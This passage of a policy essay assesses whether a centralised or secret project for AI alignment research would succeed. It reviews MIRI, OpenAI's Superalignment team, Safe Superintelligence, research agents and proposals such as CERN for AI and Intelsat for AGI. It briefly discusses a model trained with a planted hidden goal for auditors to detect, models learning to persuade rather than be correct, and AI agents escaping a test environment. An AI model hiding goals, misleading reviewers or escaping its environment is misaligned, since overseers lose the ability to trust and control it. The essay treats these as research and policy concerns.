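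MIRI's main arguments for secrecy were about how researchers think, not the usual one about keeping ideas from rivals. Its staff had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might also make AI more capable, because they would have to consider the danger before telling anyone. They reported thinking more freely and exploring more widely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. A closed policy let them have the idea first and worry about publishing it later. MIRI also noted that early scientific work had often come from people who were solitary or geographically isolated. It did not think its half-formed ideas would be much use to outsiders yet.

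The institute expected substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble hiring, raising money and getting criticism from outsiders, and it would no longer speed up other people's work by sharing ideas as they came. It still expected to work significantly faster overall.

MIRI's research had the ambitious aim of finding a new basis for building AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to letting a training process adjust the weights. In spring 2019, *2018 in review* (2019) called the previous year great and predicted that MIRI would probably hire six to eight people by the end of the year. In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's verdict that the research had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory.

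Soares did not blame secrecy, and it would be unfair to do so on this evidence. MIRI was small, its goal was extremely hard, and nobody ran an open version of the same research for comparison. Most of the field was pursuing the opposite approach, so few outsiders could have helped. But secrecy did not speed up the research as MIRI had predicted, or at least not enough.

MIRI partly tested physical isolation during the pandemic. In March 2020 it moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural areas, where many of its researchers lived together. They reported surprisingly large benefits from the quiet and from living together, including faster feedback and more willingness to change course. The biggest change was giving up on the closed research. This is a self-report from an unusual year, but it suggests that a secluded group can admit failure quickly when its leaders do the research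 themselves and have no sponsor to impress.

Outsiders learned less from the failure than they should have. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that for some subjects, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried, what worked and what didn't. Other researchers could spend years repeating an approach that failed. MIRI did publish other work in the same period, such as a mathematical framework for reasoning when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true, but it warned that its public research was not representative of all its research.

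### Superalignment and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's Superalignment team had much better resources, at least on paper. The company announced the team in July 2023, put Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge, and gave them four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

Its best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The team used a model at about the level of GPT-2, an early and fairly poor language model, to label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than the model that had labeled the examples. With an adjustment that rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers, it typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The technique worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The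 experiment was a clever way to study a future problem with present models, since the weak model stood in for people and GPT-4 for a superhuman AI. But the researchers already had the right answers, which people supervising a real superintelligence would not have.

The team lasted ten months. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that it had been struggling to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never delivered the promised fifth of its computing power. The team was neither isolated nor secret, so its failure isn't evidence about either feature. But it shows that a generous budget does little to help a project if the sponsor can divert it. A government could protect a project better by writing its budget into law, though a later legislature could change that law.

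Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company is the nearest thing to a well-funded, closed project, and it planned to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had about 20 employees and asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking box. By April investors had put in roughly $150 million for each of those employees. Daniel Gross, one of the three founders, left for Meta that summer. In November Sutskever said in an interview that he was reconsidering the plan to go straight to superintelligence, partly because people may need to see powerful AI in use to understand it.

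The company also differs from the proposed project because it is trying to build superintelligence as well as align it. Its silence could mean that it has made a great discovery or no progress at all. Investors can tolerate that for a few years because they might become very rich, but a government would have to justify the same silence to taxpayers.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute took nearly the opposite approach when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with optional access to computing power and expert advice. The fund supports work in subjects as varied as cryptography, game theory and cognitive science. The fund's £27 million would pay for 27 projects if every grant were for the maximum, or 90 if the average grant were £300,000.

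OpenAI has its own alignment researchers but contributed $7.5 million to pay outsiders. It thinks companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no special advantage in many kinds of theoretical work. If today's main methods stop working as AI improves, the field will need people who were not relying on them. The same reasoning supports adding a dissenting approach to a set of approaches that share one assumption.

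The fund can't test whether a central project would do better. Its budget is about 1% of what investors gave Safe Superintelligence, and its researchers mostly stay where they are and study different questions.

### What AI research labour changes

All these efforts started when people did nearly all the research, but that is changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

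The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning made up a small part of their activity, and compares them to a layer of parallel workers around human researchers, who decide what needs doing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* puts their effort at 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour.

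So far, agents mainly speed up the parts of research that can be done in parallel. Help Net Security warns that tasks which are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, which is the point behind Amdahl's law. If the same is true of alignment, a project could run thousands of agents and still have to wait for a few people to have the right idea.

AI could eventually shorten the serial part as well, if it becomes good at conceptual work. Steps that depend on one another must be done in order, so adding people doesn't help, but a faster thinker could finish each step sooner. If agents could do in a day the conceptual work that takes a theorist months, even Soares's 25-year chains would shrink.

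*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The gap exists because a computer can score a proof or a program during training far more reliably than it can score a research plan.

The evaluator METR tested models on abilities relevant to AI research and development in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review story, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring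 philosophical arguments.

Those two tasks are central to alignment research, because somebody has to invent tests that would expose a dangerous model and judge whether an argument for a model's safety holds up. Poor results on them matter more for alignment than for research on making AI more capable, where a benchmark usually shows whether an idea worked. Newsroom America also mentions a METR study which suggests that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI speeds up alignment research less than that, AI labour could widen the gap that a central project is supposed to close.

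Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by turning open-ended problems into checkable ones. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and set AI agents to find it. Because the researchers had planted the goal, they could score the answers. An agent working alone succeeded 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations. This is real alignment work that agents can do in parallel, and a central project could help the whole field by building hundreds of such tests. But planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own, so success would need to be checked against natural cases.

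Relying on AI labour is also risky. A model trained to produce research that reviewers approve of may learn to be more convincing than correct, and thousands of copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, while keeping those systems aligned. The many people who hope to use AI to solve alignment would need to trust it before they had finished the work meant to make it trustworthy. Using each generation of AI to check the next might avoid this problem, if people slow down enough to do it.

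Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one of many defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI. If they are right, some of the money for a giant alignment project would do more good elsewhere.

### Models and computing power, or people?

Before it used agents, Anthropic asked four teams of people to find the model's hidden goal. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer does, and it failed. Four teams are a tiny sample, and their skills may have differed, but the result fits the wider pattern that the most useful experiments need more access than the public gets.

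An isolated project on a closed network can't rent a company's model over the internet, so it would need the model's weights on its own computers. Companies would have to hand over their most valuable property, and do so again every few months as models improved. Otherwise, the project would study old models with the help of old agents while the companies its staff came from used better ones. A government could force companies to share their weights, but it could also send researchers to work inside the companies without building a new town.

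Computing power is a large expense too. Fortune reports that in mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. In OpenAI's November report the figure was $2,400 at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. At $2,400 a day and 250 working days a year, each researcher would use $600,000 of AI. For 300 researchers that is $180 million a year, not counting any large experiments on models. If all 300 used $23,000 a day, the total would be about $1.7 billion, nearly three times the $600 million that salaries for 300 senior people might cost.

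At list prices, the Alignment Project's whole fund of roughly $36 million would cover a year of AI agents for only about 60 researchers, leaving nothing for their salaries. Companies pay less than this to run their own models, and a government might negotiate a discount. Theorists who work mostly with pen and paper could manage on much less. Other researchers would probably benefit more from guaranteed computing power and deep access to the newest models than from moving to the same place.

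## How do the actual proposals measure up?

Hardly any published proposals are for an isolated site where people would work only on alignment. Most of the well-known ones involve building advanced AI as well as studying its safety, which costs far more and adds its own danger.

Two proposals from 2023 start from safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI Safety Project, a large international laboratory devoted solely to safety research. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, proposed a broader American version in Politico and in FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023).

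The other five would put the building of advanced AI under joint control:

- The British investor Ian Hogarth suggested "the Island" in the Financial Times in April 2023. It would be a heavily secured facility, cut off from outside networks, and the only place where anyone could legally try to build AI far beyond human abilities.
- MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it later in 2023.
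- *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and others published in 2024, is its successor. It starts with a 20-year ban on superintelligence and adds a joint laboratory called GUARD.
- CERN for AI is a mainly European laboratory designed by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, give the details.
- "Intelsat for AGI" is MacAskill's plan for a project led by the United States and shared with eight allies. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

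| Proposal | Large funding | One place | One direction | Isolation | Secrecy | Members | Access to frontier models | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Project | yes, no figure | probably | yes | no | for companies' secrets | governments, companies, nonprofits | by agreement with companies | safety findings published |
| Hammond's project | several billion dollars | no | yes | computers only | for the riskiest work | US government and companies | companies must take part | outside scientists study large models |
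| The Island | no figure | yes | probably | yes | probably | governments | builds its own | not specified |
| MAGIC | no figure | not specified | yes | probably | yes | states that sign | builds its own | by member states |
| *A Narrow Path* | no figure | not specified | yes | not specified | probably | states that sign | builds its own | separate commission |
| CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | partly | partly | for sensitive work | for sensitive work | EU and nearby states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | builds its own | two expert boards, some public audits |
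| Intelsat for AGI | no figure | no | yes | not specified | probably | nine founders, others may join | builds its own through companies | by member states |

The Island comes closest to having all five features but is the least detailed. The two most detailed plans, CERN for AI and Intelsat for AGI, spread their work over several countries.

### Projects that start from safety research

Ho and colleagues would give the AI Safety Project its own engineers, a lot of computing power and access to companies' models. It would publish its safety findings and could license other valuable inventions to its members. They hope its international standing would attract people who would not otherwise work on AI safety.

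Their models include CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. ITER is a poor precedent for a project that needs results quickly. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the machine in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed moving the start of research to 2034. Members make many of the parts at home, so one supplier's delay can hold up everyone else.

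Ho works at Google DeepMind and one co-author was then at OpenAI, so they had a close view of what companies might object to. They worry that the project would take safety researchers away from frontier developers, when working near the developers may be the best way to understand the systems. They propose letting company researchers hold a second post at the project. Catalini found that laboratories in Paris kept collaborating after they moved apart, which suggests that part-time contact could work.

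Ho and colleagues worry more about access to models. A researcher with enough access could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's outputs, or learn how to rebuild it, so companies might refuse. They think that people can design tests and attacks with the kind of access a customer has. That now looks optimistic, because in Anthropic's experiment with a hidden goal, the only team that failed was the one restricted to such access. They argue more convincingly that research on a model's internal workings needs the weights but may not need the newest model, though researchers using an older model would miss any behaviour that appears only in the newest one.

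The AI Safety Project's most helpful feature is its combination of large resources and open publication. Its biggest weakness is that it depends on companies agreeing to share their models, though governments could legally require them to. Ho and colleagues themselves leave open whether such a project would be the most effective way to do safety research.

Hammond's project would have that legal power. It would compel the leading American companies to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. It would also sort AI development into three levels of risk. Companies could work freely at the lowest level, would need safety tests and outside audits at the middle level, and could do the riskiest training only in government data centres with no outside connections. Other government data centres would let academics study the inner workings of large models, which few could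 otherwise afford to do.

Despite its name, the project would also make AI more capable. Hammond wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies find economical, including some that may be dangerous, so that people learn what such models can do years before anyone sells them. He accepts that this could produce a superintelligence, but thinks it would be better to find out under controlled conditions. If alignment turns out to be as difficult as the pessimists think, then either humanity was doomed anyway or the project will have produced hard evidence for shutting everything down.

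That argument leaves out the important possibility that alignment is solvable but slow, in which case a government that pushed past the frontier would use up the time researchers needed. The escape of OpenAI's agents also shows that a test environment can be less secure than its builders think, although a data centre with no outside connection would be harder to escape.

Hammond's budget is out of date too. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and thought several billion dollars would be enough to explore far beyond it. Petropoulos and colleagues note that OpenAI and its partners announced a $100 billion investment in American data centres in January 2025. A government that wanted to overtake the companies would now need much more than Hammond expected.

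The power to make companies share their models is the best part of Hammond's plan, and the aim of building more powerful models is the most dangerous part. A government could adopt that power without pursuing that aim. It would also need something like Hastings-Woodhouse's oversight measures, since Hammond says little about who would check the officials in charge.

### One permitted laboratory

The Island, MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* would each reserve the most advanced work for one laboratory. This would remove the race that gives companies a reason to hurry past safety problems. The laboratory's researchers would also have access to the most advanced models, because the laboratory would own the only ones.

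Hogarth proposed that anything made on the Island could be sold only if it was provably safe. Nobody can yet prove that a capable general-purpose model is safe, so for now the proposal would amount to a ban on commercial AI above a certain level, plus a research site. People who fear superintelligence may think that well worth having, but the benefit would come from the ban, which could be imposed without the Island.

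MAGIC also depends on a worldwide ban. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis explicitly set aside whether such a ban is politically possible and what rules would enforce it, which leaves out the hardest part. *A Narrow Path* addresses that part first. Governments would prevent superintelligence for 20 years and meanwhile build international institutions, including a commission to supervise development. This gives research that must be done in sequence more time than any other proposal does. The longest chains of work in Soares's hypothetical example took 25 years, so even 20 might not be enough, but it is far better than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

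In all three proposals, the biggest threat to results is that research would follow a single direction. Los Alamos had its own experts and similar equipment, so it could show that Livermore's X-ray laser was infeasible. Under these bans, nobody outside the one laboratory would have comparable models to use to find its mistakes. The laboratory could reduce this danger by giving the same problems to several independent teams. That would be harder on the Island, where isolation would also cut those teams off from outside critics.

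Hogarth's later appointment is a fair indication of what governments would accept at the time. Two months after his essay appeared, Britain made him chair of the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which has no power to stop anyone from building advanced AI.

### CERN for AI

Petropoulos and colleagues spent five months on their blueprint and offer it as a starting point. Their proposed laboratory would have two kinds of programme. Most programmes would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A programme director with a lot of freedom would pay teams in universities and companies to work on one ambitious problem for five to seven years. Sensitive programmes would use full-time staff at a secure central site.

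This arrangement follows the evidence better than any other in the table. It isolates only the work that needs isolation, lets several countries take part in the rest, and backs several approaches at once. Petropoulos and colleagues would be satisfied if only about 10% of programmes met their goals. With 20 independent programmes that each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If all 20 depended on one assumption that was as likely to be false as true, and each still had a 10% chance overall, the chance of at least one success would drop to 49%.

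The laboratory's managers would therefore need to choose programmes with conflicting basic assumptions. The rules for the Mission Alignment Board, which would audit the laboratory and advise on which programmes to start, could make this harder. The board's members would propose their own successors, subject to approval by the member states, so one school of thought could keep control of the board for a long time.

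In other ways the oversight is good. The director would have no authority over either expert board, which avoids the Human Brain Project's mistake of letting the same person run the project and sit on the boards advising it. The Mission Alignment Board would carry out audits that managers could not influence, and would publish parts of them. Governments would set strategy but stay out of daily decisions.

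The laboratory's purpose is a bigger problem. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to make Europe more competitive and secure from the first day, and eventually to advance the state of the art in AI. They expect spending to shift towards quick results, so they would reserve at least 25% of staff spending and computing power for foundational research. On a budget of €30 to €35 billion, that is roughly €8 billion. Not all of it would go to alignment, because foundational research includes making models reason more reliably, which also makes them more capable.

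A promise to set aside a share of resources is also easy to break. OpenAI announced that its Superalignment team would get a fifth of its computing power, but reportedly never delivered it. Members of CERN for AI would have more protection if the founding law set a minimum share and outside auditors checked that it was met.

The proposed legal form, an EU joint undertaking, can be quick to set up. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for supercomputers, was operating ten months after its proposal. But European auditors found that it still had only 36 staff in 2023, partly because of trouble recruiting specialists. CERN for AI would be free to pay more, but its programmes would still last longer than the window many researchers expect.

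The proposal's use of parallel, mostly open programmes is the feature most likely to produce results. The biggest threat is that alignment would have to compete with Europe's economic ambitions for money and attention.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published in January as work in progress. He chose the founding members for their bargaining power as well as their politics. Five are the English-speaking allies that already share intelligence. The other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) make equipment or parts that chip factories need, which they could threaten to withhold if the United States went ahead alone.

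The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI. Members would agree not to train large models elsewhere without permission. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ calculations per training run and lets members go above it if inspectors can confirm that the model won't be able to automate much of AI research. Countries that didn't join but followed the rules would get a share of the profits.

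The project's main benefit for alignment would be control over the pace of AI development. MacAskill thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI systems can do research, because people could use those systems to work on safety before going further. No company can control the pace while its rivals keep going.

The voting rules would give the United States most of the control, as Forethought intends. It would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders would together hold 15%, and cooperative countries would receive 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

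A gap in the draft treaty could let the United States pass major decisions by itself. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 68%. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a requirement that would prevent this, that two-thirds of the founding members also agree, but the treaty text omits it. A final treaty would presumably restore it, since the smaller members would otherwise have little reason to join.

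Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will share control of an important technology in exchange for partners. It began in 1964 under temporary agreements that gave the American member about 61% of the votes, and permanent agreements later reduced American influence. But engineers had already shown that communications satellites worked, so Intelsat's task was to pay for a network and run it. An AGI project would have to solve a scientific problem that nobody yet understands.

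The most helpful feature of this plan is the power to slow down. Its biggest risk is the lack of competitors, especially if the members hired only one company. Splitting the model's weights among governments would make it harder for any one of them to seize the model, but it wouldn't help expose a mistaken approach to alignment.

MacAskill's doubts have grown partly because he now thinks companies are more likely to solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If he is right, the case for any central project is weaker, including one that does only safety research. The improvement in companies' models since 2025 gives his view some support, but that evidence comes from systems that people can still check.

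### Four alternatives

A government that wanted more alignment research could simply give grants to many groups, as Britain's Alignment Project does. That project is too new to judge, and the method has hardly been tried on a large scale. CERN for AI would reserve about €8 billion for foundational research, more than 200 times the size of the British fund. Grants let researchers stay where they are and can support conflicting approaches. But they can't make a company open its newest model, and they give nobody the authority to move researchers to a new problem quickly, as Oppenheimer did in 1944.

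A second option is to link national institutes, some of which already exist. In September 2026 the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, backed an institute for the Netherlands, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). If several institutes test the same model, one may notice what another missed. But such institutes mostly test for dangers and do less work on new methods, and they usually rely on companies for access to models. They also compete for the same few experts. Petropoulos and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Office has struggled to attract leading scientists, while the British institute hired quickly by avoiding normal bureaucracy.

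If governments insisted on secrecy, they could build several closed sites and let them compete. The best argument for this is the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore, which exposed errors that an official at one laboratory could not get corrected. But it would take many talented people, and each site would be another target. The sites would also need leaders with different ideas about alignment.

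*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for working on how to verify a treaty first, because a new laboratory does not stop anyone else from building dangerous AI and governments cannot agree to stop unless they can check on each other. Similarly, the slowdown statement that AI company employees signed in July 2026 calls for an international effort on technical and governance tools, as Fortune reports, but not for a laboratory.

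Several of the proposals depend on verification, so it isn't an alternative to them. The Island, MAGIC, *A Narrow Path* and Intelsat for AGI all restrict advanced training elsewhere, and their members would need to be able to detect cheating before they could rely on the restriction. Large training runs need big data centres, which makes them easier to find than a secret biology laboratory.

Verification would also get harder over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites. Ho and colleagues also warn that negotiations over inspection are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the treaty banning biological weapons.

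The argument that a laboratory would distract from a treaty is strong against one that would build AGI, because it would need the same political attention and might make rivals more suspicious. The argument is weaker against a modest programme of alignment research. Most of the people who can design inspection equipment don't study how models generalise, so governments could pay for both. A treaty would also only give researchers more time, and they would still have to solve alignment.

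### What governments have agreed to

Two international statements in the autumn of 2026 show what many governments would support, and neither includes a joint laboratory. The first came out on 21 September (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its signatories want mandatory testing before companies release a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

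That last idea resembles one in another note in Forethought's series, which proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month at such a threshold and invite other countries to draft treaties. The September call is much vaguer. It sets no thresholds or deadline and only asks governments to "explore" the institution.

By 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20.

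Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call of November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reports that six countries and ten companies signed initially and that the statement remained open to new signatures. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

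The Paris Call mainly concerns testing, responsibility for harm, and warnings about incidents. Developers promise ways to shut their models down, including during training, and policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the statement lacks teeth. That criticism is fair, since the statement sets no deadlines and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". But the signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to set up a public collection of test methods and results, which would help alignment researchers directly.

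Seven European countries have gone further and launched a joint laboratory, but not one for alignment. The European Future AI Lab (EFAI), launched in Paris on 2 December, will work on frontier models to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) likewise presents it as a boost to "sovereign" European AI research.

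According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), EFAI is a nonprofit that will use publicly funded computing time, and private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted about €25 billion of their budget for data centres, which leaves €5 to €10 billion over three years for everything else. EFAI's private money is between 5 and 10% of what they thought a European laboratory would need each year, excluding data centres.

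No government has publicly committed to a joint laboratory for alignment. The United States relies mainly on voluntary pledges by companies, including six companies' promise to hire outside auditors. The seven European countries could reserve part of EFAI's computing time for alignment much more quickly than they could found another institution. EFAI's researchers could then study frontier models as their colleagues built them.
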